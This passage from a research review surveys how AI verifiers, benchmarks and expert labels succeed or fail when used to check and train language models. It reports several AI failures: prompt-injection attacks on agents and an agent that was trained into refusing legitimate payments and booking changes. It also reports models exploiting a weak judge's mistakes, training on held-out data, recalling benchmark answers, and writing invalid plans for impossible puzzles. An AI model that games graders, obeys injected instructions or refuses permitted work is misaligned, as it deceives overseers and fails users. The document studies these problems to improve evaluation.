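Wu and Raghunathan's verifiers came from the same family of models as their generators. Lu and colleagues tested how much this matters, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. Models judged their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. For each pairing, they calculated the *verifier gain*, the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. This is the improvement that the filtering formula in the theory section predicts. In a test with 12 of the models, they let the generator retry up to ten times until the verifier accepted an answer, and the predicted gains matched the real ones well.

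Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checks by another model in the same family, and most from checks by a model from a different family. For the two strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, self-checking added almost nothing. One possible reason is that these models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. Counting phrases is a crude measure, because a phrase may be a verbal habit rather than a sign of a useful check.

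Another reason is that models tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. More accurate models also had higher false-positive rates when they judged their own answers or those of related models. The worked example in the theory section relies on a similar assumption, that the errors left after training would be ones the original verifier tends to miss.

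Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training. The training made the models much better at solving problems and better at checking answers from other model families, but less able to improve their own answers by checking them. This fits the view that training can make it unnecessary for a model to check its own answers, while checking by a different model remains useful.

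Checking helped most in mathematics and in puzzles such as Sudoku, where a proposed solution is easy to test. It helped less with factual questions, because judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

These results come from models well behind today's best, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. Each answer ended in a short result that a program could mark, and the verifier could only accept or reject the answer, so the study doesn't cover essays, large programs or reviews that lead to a revision. The model families also overlap. The four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on its own model's output, and the study counts the versions of a model before and after its later training as different families.

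### Errors that models share

A second model is a useful check only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. If the models had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have chosen the same one a third of the time, but they agreed much more often. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture agreed more often than others. More accurate models also agreed more often, so the problem may grow as models improve.

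On questions about Colombian law, models that got an answer wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote missed some correct answers that individual models had given. Some of the shortfall probably comes from weaker models outvoting the best one.

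The leading companies' models also share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting may exaggerate the similarity, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong at once. But Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern for settled facts. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each answered more than 90% of questions about past share prices correctly, and their failures coincided more than twice as often as chance would predict.

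Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much such correlation matters. Suppose that two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims they see, and that their errors have correlation ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each of two models accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept the same 4%. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, that share rises to 9.8%. Replacing the second model with an equally accurate one from another family might reduce the correlation to 0.26 and the share to 8.2%. Replacing it instead with a model from the first model's family that accepts only 10% of false claims would reduce the share more, to 6.3%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

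The two correlations in the example come from the study, which compared 15 open models on five sets of true and false claims. It used *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it processes a claim. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

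Lu and colleagues did find an advantage for a different family, but they tested something different. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, both models judged claims that neither had written, so neither could favour its own way of reasoning. Changing the family probably helps mainly by removing that bias. It doesn't remove misconceptions that both families share, and a developer would need to test the particular pair to find out how many there are.

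Such a test normally needs quality labels, but Gorbett and colleagues show that some shared errors can be detected without them. They give both models two statements, exactly one of which must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. If both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers can't be distinguished from correct ones without labels. The method therefore gives a minimum number of shared errors, which can be close to zero even when the models share many.

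### Checkers that apply the rules exactly

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on three kinds of task for which a simple program can determine for certain whether a solution is valid, without relying on a model's judgement. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, connected points must have different colours. In the planning tasks, a sequence of moves has to rearrange a set of blocks.

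When GPT-4 criticised and revised its own solutions, its results got worse in almost every task, largely because it rejected many correct solutions. When a program checked the solutions instead, results improved substantially. The amount of feedback made little difference, and repeating the original prompt without feedback until the program accepted a solution kept most of the improvement. In these tasks, the check helped mainly by determining when to stop. Wu and Raghunathan did find that feedback helped, but the generator seldom solved the problems they used, so repeating the prompt would rarely have produced a correct solution.

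The same research group later tested whether a model trained to reason still needed the program. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave block puzzles to o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. The model solved 97.8% of the puzzles with three to five blocks, compared with 62.6% for the best ordinary language model, but only 23.6% of the puzzles that needed at least 20 moves. A developer who had tested only the short puzzles might have concluded that the check was unnecessary.

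o1-preview also attempted 100 puzzles that had no solution. It recognised 27 as impossible, but for 54 it wrote a full plan, which had to be wrong. Adding an external verifier improved the model's results further and guaranteed that every plan the system accepted was valid, although it couldn't guarantee that the system would find one. Newer models would probably do much better on the same puzzles, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the model because it comes from the verifier.

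### Values that the model doesn't know

A program can check moves or arithmetic using only the rules and the proposed solution, but for many questions the check also needs information from elsewhere. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 528 questions about chemicals and materials. The answers included molecular formulas and formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements).

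Asking the models to criticise their own answers didn't help. For formation energies, the share of stated values that were wrong rose from 31% to 38%, because the models spoiled 55 right answers and corrected only 35 wrong ones. A more elaborate method, where the model writes its own checking questions and answers them separately, was no better.

The researchers then used a program that extracts the value from an answer and compares it with a chemical database. If the two values differ, the program gives the model the database value and prompts it to answer again. This reduced the error rate for molecular formulas from 22% to 4%.

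Polat and colleagues separate finding an error from repairing it. Let *e* be the original error rate, *d* the share of wrong answers that the check detects, and *r* the share of those that the model then repairs. Let *f* be the share of right answers that the check wrongly flags, and *b* the share of those that the model then spoils. The new error rate is

e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)fb.

For molecular formulas, *e* was 22%, *d* was 82% and *r* was 97%. Ignoring false alarms, the formula gives 4.5%, close to the measured 4%. Repair succeeded in 80% to 97% of cases for every type of value, but detection ranged from 19% to 94%. The model could usually use the correct value once it had it, so the limit was how many errors the program could find.

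A warning without a correct value helped much less. The researchers added a second detector that flagged an answer when the model gave different values on repeated attempts. This raised detection for formation energies from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy didn't improve. When the models retried the flagged answers, only 46% were correct. The detector also flagged many answers that were already correct.

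Some of the benefit did not require outside information. For formation energies, generating eight answers and selecting one gave an error rate of 21%, lower than the 24% from database corrections. The models had evidently seen many of these values and could produce them some of the time. Training might teach a model to give such a value first, as in sharpening. For the formulas of rare compounds, none of the samples contained the correct answer, so sharpening could not help.

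The database helped stronger models less on formulas. Its corrections reduced formula errors from 46% to 1% for Qwen3-235B and from 20% to 2% for DeepSeek v4 Pro. GPT-5.5 started with an error rate of only 1%, and the change for Claude Sonnet 5, from 10% to 8%, was not statistically significant. On the half-lives of isotopes, including very obscure ones, the four models' combined accuracy rose from 81% to 91%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 both appeared to improve, though their individual gains were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Better models may therefore still need a lookup, but mainly for rarer facts.

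A check against an external source can also be wrong. When the program checked band gaps, a property that affects how materials conduct electricity, it flagged 116 answers as wrong, but 107 were correct. The models had given measured values, while the database contained calculated ones that are systematically too low. In another test, the program checked the chemical facts behind 52 calculations but not the final results, and the accuracy of the results didn't improve. When it also checked the results, accuracy rose from 83% to 90%.

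Davidson and colleagues tested how well a model handles facts without a database. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It did better at judging scores that someone else proposed, accepting 80% of the correct ones and rejecting 88% of the wrong ones. If it separately judged a correct score and a wrong one for the same game, it would accept only the correct one about 70% of the time, only the wrong one about 2% of the time, and both or neither in the remaining cases. The model's judgement is useful here, but someone else has to supply the correct score.

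Raising the reasoning effort didn't close this gap, and it made little difference to how often the models produced correct facts or how well they judged them overall. This is a problem for the view that a model can review its work as it reasons, at least when the review is about facts. The gap was also wider in the smaller models that companies distil from their largest ones. The smaller models kept much of the larger models' ability to accept true statements but were worse at rejecting false ones, which is what a reviewer most needs to do.

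Later training can also undo earlier gains. When Davidson and colleagues trained their open models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. A check that had become unnecessary could therefore become useful again after further training.

### Training for fewer retries and keeping the check

Salas (2026), in *Governance Records as Supervision*, trains a generator on verified work but intends to keep the verifier. The task is again to rearrange blocks, but something changes partway through and the model has to write a new plan. An existing program, VAL, checks whether each plan works.

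Salas gave 32 puzzles to Qwen3-14B with its thinking mode on and allowed eight attempts at each. VAL accepted a plan for 24 of them. Salas then fine-tuned the same model on those 24 plans, so that it could answer with thinking off. On 80 new puzzles, with one attempt each, the results were:

| Model | Plans that VAL accepted |
|---|---|
| Thinking off, before training | 1 of 80 |
| Thinking on, before training | 30 of 80 |
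| Thinking off, after training | 57 of 80 |

The trained model used about 1/86 as many tokens as the thinking mode that supplied its examples. Salas repeated the training eight times with different random seeds, and VAL accepted between 45 and 70 plans in every test. However, the puzzles had only five or six blocks, and all the repetitions used the same 24 training plans.

It is less clear that VAL had to choose the training examples. In another comparison, the model chose its own 24 plans, 20 of which were valid. In the first run, training on VAL's choices led to 102 successes on 160 puzzles, while training on the model's own choices led to 69. Over eight further runs, VAL's average advantage was small, 39.0% to 35.8%, and in some runs the model's own choices worked better. The experiment is strong evidence that this kind of training works, but not that selection by VAL reliably improves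 it.

VAL is still needed after training. Even in the best test, 10 of the 80 plans were invalid, and without VAL a user would have no simple way to tell which ones. Salas treats the trained model's output as a proposal that VAL must still accept, and the training is meant to raise the share of plans that pass the first time. If every attempt had the same chance of success, then with thinking off the original model would need about 80 attempts for each accepted plan, and the trained model about 1.4. In practice the failures probably cluster on the harder puzzles, where further attempts may fail too. Salas would send those puzzles to another model or a person, and use the corrected plans for training only after an authorized person had approved them.

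## Studies of how reliable quality labels are

Most of the experiments so far had a way to settle whether an output was good. Salas used VAL, the mathematics experiments mostly used known answers, and DeepSeekMath-V2 used mathematicians' scores. Much of the work people send for review has nothing comparable. No program can decide whether a research plan is worth three months of someone's time, or whether a code change will be a nuisance to maintain. A developer who wants to train a model on such work needs another source of quality labels.

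### Where labels come from

The table lists the main sources of labels, roughly from the most exact to the most open to dispute.

| Source | Cost | What a "good" label establishes | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Little per proof, but someone has to write the statement in formal language | Every step follows | The formal statement is not the intended one |
| Unit tests | Little per run, but someone has to write the tests | The code passed these tests | The tests are too strict or too lax |
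| Reference answer | Little per answer, once someone knows the right one | The final answer matches | The reference is wrong, or faulty reasoning led to a right answer |
| Rubric scored by a model | Some computation per output, plus expert time to write the rubric | A model judged that the output met the criteria | The model misses a flaw, or the rubric omits something important |
| Expert judgement | Minutes to hours of an expert's time per output | One expert approved | Another expert would not have |
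| Later outcome | The cost of carrying out the work, and sometimes years of waiting | The work had the measured effect | The measure is a poor stand-in for quality |

A more exact source of quality labels is not always better, because it may measure something narrower than what the developer cares about. For example, a proof checker would accept a formal version of the first Manin "solution", even though that solution proved the wrong theorem.

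### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench is a widely used test of programming ability, built from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests the project's developers wrote for their own fix. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems, three per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Its labels therefore had more human checking than most from the start.

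OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One description mentioned a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

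About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are faulty. That is a minimum, because the audit left out the problems that o3 usually solved. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84%, and progress by the best models had slowed at 80.9%.

Some models passed tests that should have been nearly impossible to pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Passing tests like these is better evidence that the model saw the answer in training than that it can fix bugs.

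OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct fixes, and others accept incomplete ones. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, the models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

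This audit also compared AI and human labellers. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents then investigated. A researcher made the final decisions, marking 200 tasks as broken. Engineers, working five to a task, marked 249. Where the agents had named a type of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The largest difference was over lax tests, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. The AI labellers' shortfall here matters because lax tests cause bad work to be labelled as good.

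### Passing the tests and being refused anyway

Even a fair set of tests covers only part of what a reviewer looks for. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers (the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project) to review 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Some of the refused changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others failed to fix the reported bug or broke other code.

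Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this correction, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower on average than their test scores.

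The 68% is a rare measurement of how consistent reviews of the same work are. Nearly a third of the changes first labelled "good" were labelled "bad" the second time. With only 47 changes, the true rate could plausibly be about 55% to 80%. The conditions were also artificial, because the bugs were old and the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being acceptable, and the human-written ones averaged about 90%. So they mostly thought the work was good, but often not quite good enough to merge. A yes-or-no label doesn't record how close a change came, and it is least stable for work near the threshold.

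METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit in one respect. Maintainers reviewed a small sample of changes that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 bugs. But OpenAI had selected problems that a strong model kept failing, whereas METR's changes came from models released in 2024 and 2025, and many of their failures were probably real. Tests that are adequate for judging a weak model can be misleading when applied to a strong one. If tests catch every wrong answer but also reject 5% of right ones, only about 2% of the rejected answers are actually right when the model is right 30% of the time, but nearly half are when it is right 95% of the time.

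METR's agents had one attempt each and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. So METR does not conclude that models cannot write acceptable changes.

### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a rubric

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI coding company Cognition that tries to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a change. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks based on their own code, along with the criteria for judging the results. Programs check some criteria, for instance by confirming that the model's own tests fail on the original, faulty code. A language model scores others, such as readability. A change that fails any criterion designated a *blocker* scores zero.

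One task is to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that a program should use to print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through this function and the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its text, the warning would be split between two places. The maintainer had made this a blocker.

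Labels of this kind took a maintainer more than 40 hours per task, including time spent testing the rubric. The maintainer had to try to write a deliberately bad solution that the rubric would pass, and then a good solution that it would fail. Lu, Pan and colleagues report 81% fewer misclassifications than on SWE-bench Pro, though this is the company's own comparison. They don't report how often a second maintainer of the same project would agree with the rubric, and METR's results suggest that this could matter. Once a rubric exists, it can score any number of attempts, but at 40 hours a task, 10,000 training tasks would take 400,000 hours of expert work.

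Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks with 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at its release in October 2026, with 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. Other models' scores fell further. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, moving from third place to sixth. The tasks changed as well as the standards, so stricter labels can't explain all of the decline.

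The preparation also showed how far accepted human work is from perfect. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Reviewers kept finding cases that the original authors had overlooked, and an AI agent found a security hole in one of the merged changes. A developer who trained a model on the merged versions because they had passed review would have trained it on some of these mistakes.

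### An exact checker with the wrong rule

For some kinds of work, a developer can write the reviewer's rules as a program. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, did this for AI agents that handle banking, travel bookings and office tasks. The danger in these settings is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email asking it to send money. A program called a gate checks each action against rules derived from a one-page security policy and blocks any that break them. It always produces the same result for the same action in the same circumstances, and it reports which rule the action broke.

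Yu used these verdicts as quality labels to train Qwen3-8B. With the gate switched off, the share of runs containing a forbidden action fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12.4% to 0.5%.

However, some of the labels were wrong. Of 570 training runs in which the agent completed its task, the gate marked 71 as violations. In 26 of these, it had refused the action the user requested. For instance, one banking rule forbids payments to anyone whom the user hasn't named and who doesn't appear in the account's history. Under that rule, if a user asked the agent to pay an attached bill without naming the company, the gate would refuse the payment. Yu writes that such a reward is exact to its rules, "not to the author's intent".

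The gate was also wrong in the other direction, because it allows a payment to anyone already in the account's history, even if an attacker's hidden instruction caused it. The 10.3% figure comes from the same gate, so it leaves out such payments. The rate of successful attacks is a better guide because it comes from a separate check in the benchmark.

After training, the agent also avoided some actions that the gate would have allowed. In one test, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs, and the share of travel tasks completed fell from 33.3% to 16.7%. The safe training runs contained no legitimate payments because the gate had refused the only successful ones. Wrong labels can't explain everything, though, since the agent also stopped creating calendar events for travel, even though the data contained 25 legitimate examples. In a separate airline test, the trained agent changed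 no bookings in 60 simulated conversations, so it broke no rules about changing bookings but also didn't help customers who needed a change.

As a low-effort precaution, Yu recommends running the gate over the untrained model's attempts to check whether it blocks any action the task required. This works if someone already knows which actions were required, as a benchmark's designers do.

### Experts who disagree

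In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a set of labels for research judgement from expert opinion, since no gate or test suite exists for it. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, each in answer to a question such as why defences that do well in tests fail in use. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

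Before the discussions, the researchers agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, little more than chance. Afterwards, a researcher agreed 49% of the time with the pair who had not been in the conversation. Agreement was clearly above chance only for post-discussion judgements made with strong confidence, where it reached 68%. It rose to 83% when Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores. Of the 353 comparisons, 65 involved strong confidence and only 19 of those also had the two-point gap.

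Comparing proposals written for different questions raised the number of pairs to 92. Other researchers would agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. A more conventional calculation gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs. Going by the study's schedule, the scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each usable pair.

That schedule left each researcher about six minutes per proposal before the discussion. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that such a set-up gives judges too few resources to form a considered opinion. The transcripts offer some support for this objection, because in 17% of the disagreements one of the researchers had misread the proposal. Giving researchers more time might produce better labels, but it would cost more.

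The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs. The others did no better than guessing, within the margin of error, and the lowest scored about 41%. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of about 10 points either way, so the order of the models means little. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at the time on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance here, so strong general ability evidently did not bring them close to the researchers' judgments.

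This is partly because the models applied a different standard. Both they and the researchers were told not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models still favoured the proposal that answered it better. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' agreement with the researchers rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the other 74 pairs. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18. That is well below the 50% expected from guessing, and a consistent preference that differs from the researchers' can produce such a score.

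### What 77% agreement means for training

Some simple arithmetic shows how good the labels might be. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently picks it with probability *q*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

For this to equal 77%, *q* must be about 87%. The 68% agreement among confident researchers corresponds to a *q* of 80%, and the original 53% agreement corresponds to a *q* of only 62%.

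On these assumptions, a perfect judge would score 87% on TASTE, and a model that scored 100% would have learned to repeat the researchers' labelling mistakes. A model trained to be a better judge than the researchers could therefore score lower than one that had only learned their preferences.

The calculation may also be too favourable, because it treats the researchers' errors as independent. Researchers can share mistakes, just as models can, and all ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre, so their agreement can't rule out shared mistakes. Random errors can partly cancel out over a large training set, but a shared error recurs consistently in the data, so a model can learn it.

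A model can also learn the wrong thing from accurate labels. When Baig and colleagues put examples of the researchers' preferences in the prompt, some models agreed with the labels more often and others less. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. Training is different from prompting, but a model trained on a small set of labels from a few people could learn the same shortcuts.

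The filtering made the labels more reliable mainly by discarding cases where people were unsure or saw little difference. A generator trained only on the remaining cases would learn to avoid clearly weak proposals, but would get little guidance on choosing between two decent ones, which is where an expert reviewer would be most useful.

### Whether comparison or criticism is easier

Choosing the better of two drafts, or pointing out a flaw in one, seems easier than grading a draft, so experts may not need to give grades. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes a benchmark on this basis. Its main labels are majority votes on which of two items is better, and absolute scores are secondary.

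There is only weak evidence that comparing proposals gives more reliable labels than scoring them separately. In TASTE, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time when it saw both proposals together and 58% when it scored them one at a time, a difference well within the margin of error. Swapping the order of the proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. The study doesn't cleanly test whether comparison helps people, because it inferred the researchers' preferences from their individual scores. METR's maintainers gave the merged human changes high marks but refused a third of them, which suggests that whether work passes may be the hardest thing to label consistently.

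The size of the difference in quality affects agreement more than the format does. For confident judgements of proposals written for different questions, requiring a two-point gap raised agreement from 64% to 79%. As training improves a generator, its drafts will tend to become more alike in quality, and the comparisons it can still learn from will be the close ones, which are harder to judge.

Criticism has been more reliable, at least where a critic can point to the fault. Anyone can open the SWE-bench tests and see that they import `get_annotation`, and DeepSeek's automatic labels for proofs likewise relied on a reported flaw being easier to confirm than to find. In TASTE, about a third of the disagreements were of this kind, arising because one researcher had misread the proposal, both had found the text confusing, or one did not know of relevant earlier work. Pointing to the text does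 not settle the disagreements in which researchers had different expectations about matters of fact, such as how widely a technique would work (23%), or gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility (21%).

As with DeepSeek's labels, though, a lack of criticism may only mean that the critic missed a problem. The AI agents, for example, missed many of the lax tests in SWE-bench Pro.

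### Waiting for the outcome

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) takes its labels from experimental results, which can settle disagreements between researchers about how an experiment will turn out. The model under test designs experiments for one of eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. A separate coding agent, the same for everyone, runs the experiments and reports back, and a program scores the final result on hidden data. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful Nvidia processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, with at least two on each task, and used the best attempt at each task as the standard.

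The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached comparable results about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In TASTE, by contrast, models could barely predict what experts preferred. The contrast shows that a low rate of agreement with experts is poor evidence, by itself, that a model can't do good research. It doesn't show that the TASTE researchers were wrong, because the two studies tested different skills and mostly different models.

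Such labels take a lot of work to produce. Each task took about 30 hours to design, the experts spent 4 to 16 hours preparing, and testing 20 models took more than 900 attempts. The scores also had to be checked, so an AI auditor searched every run for forbidden shortcuts, and the researchers confirmed its findings by hand. A third of the invalid submissions involved training on data set aside for checking progress. The auditor found no such problem in the final submissions of the strongest models.

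Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks whose results are quick and easy to measure, unlike those of much research. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research judgement, used how quickly a paper gathers citations. Models predicted this badly, but the researchers suspected that citations were a flawed measure of quality. The outcome of a contract or a safety plan may take years to appear, and if a reviewer prevents a failure, there is no failure to record.

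## Experiments on training with wrong labels

Good labels are expensive, so developers have reason to train on cheaper ones and tolerate some mistakes. How many they can tolerate depends on the kind of mistake. A *random* error is unrelated to what the model wrote, as if a grader rolled a die and reversed one verdict in six. A *systematic* error depends on the output, as when a grader accepts any answer that opens confidently. A model can learn to exploit a systematic error, in this case by opening its answers confidently, but it can't influence a random one.

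### When random errors only slow learning

The RLVR algorithm GRPO has the model write a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training therefore works as long as right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an exact condition. Let TPR, the true-positive rate, be the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and let FPR be its false-positive rate. The average reward is TPR for a right answer and FPR for a wrong one, so what counts is the difference

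J = TPR − FPR.

If *p* is the model's chance of giving a wrong answer, then in the simplest version of their theory *p* changes at the rate

−η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the rewards vary. When J is positive, errors become rarer. When J is zero, the model drifts, and when J is negative, training makes it worse. A positive J affects only how fast errors disappear, which is the point of the paper's title.

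The verifier in the earlier filtering example accepted 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its J is 0.6, so training with it should run at roughly 60% of full speed. A verifier that accepted 60% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones would have a J of −0.1, and training with it would make the model worse.

A verifier's accuracy is a poor substitute for its J. Suppose a model gets 10% of hard questions right. A verifier that rejects every answer is correct 90% of the time, but its J is zero and the model learns nothing from it. A verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones is correct only 63% of the time, but its J is 0.5 and the model can learn from it.

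Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems and randomly reversed some of the unit tests' verdicts. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training.

| Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
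| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results changed in the predicted direction. At the same J, accepting wrong programs did more damage than rejecting right ones. But training lasted only two passes through the data, so it isn't clear whether the noisy runs would have caught up with the clean one.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each. The model's score, roughly the share of tests passed, rose from 0.49 to 0.89 with correct verdicts. Reversing up to 20% of the verdicts changed the final score by at most one point, and reversing 30% lowered it by about two. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so they don't claim a general tolerance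 threshold.

Plesner and colleagues also chose a mild kind of noise. Each reversal applied to the whole group of answers to a question, so it turned a correct lesson into its opposite. If 20% of the lessons are backwards, they cancel another 20%, leaving 60% of the original signal. Reversing the verdicts on individual answers instead scrambles the comparisons within a group. At a rate of 10%, this lowered the model's best score from 0.900 to 0.864, whereas reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891. The program also drew new reversals each time a problem came up again, so no mistake was permanent. They say that these experiments do not model a verifier with lasting blind spots.

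Some models also tolerate random error better than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers. In one of them, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost only about four points on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, while a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so the literature may make training look more robust than it is.

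### Cheap judges in place of good ones

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* is a more realistic test because it uses actual language-model judges, whose mistakes are not random. Various models scored answers to medical, legal and financial questions against rubrics, and small Qwen3 models trained on the scores. With Gemma 4 26B as the judge, the trained models averaged one point below those trained with the best judge available. Grading cost an estimated 98.8% less than with the expensive models used as references.

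A judge's agreement with those references did not reliably predict how well its students did. On one set of medical questions, GPT oss 20B agreed with the references more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the model it trained scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for Grok's. On a harder set, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had about the same agreement score, 0.76, but Gemma produced one of the best students, while Qwen3 8B, which judged its own answers, ended up worse than before training.

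The reference judges were also models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) and applied the same rubrics as the cheap judges, so this test does not penalize a judge for missing a flaw that the rubric omits or that all the models miss. Two human experts checked 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no errors, but a judge that was wrong 6% of the time would pass such a check about one time in 20. Nobody trained a model with the reference judges, so it is unknown how much a model would have gained from better labels.

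Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests used in training with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass, then ran the real tests to evaluate the results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached 0.871 on the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores for it kept rising. There was only one run with each judge, but this pattern is what one would expect if the model was learning to exploit the smaller judge's mistakes.

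### Mistakes that a model can learn to use

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a verifier that was exact except for one fault they had added deliberately. When the verifier had no fault, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

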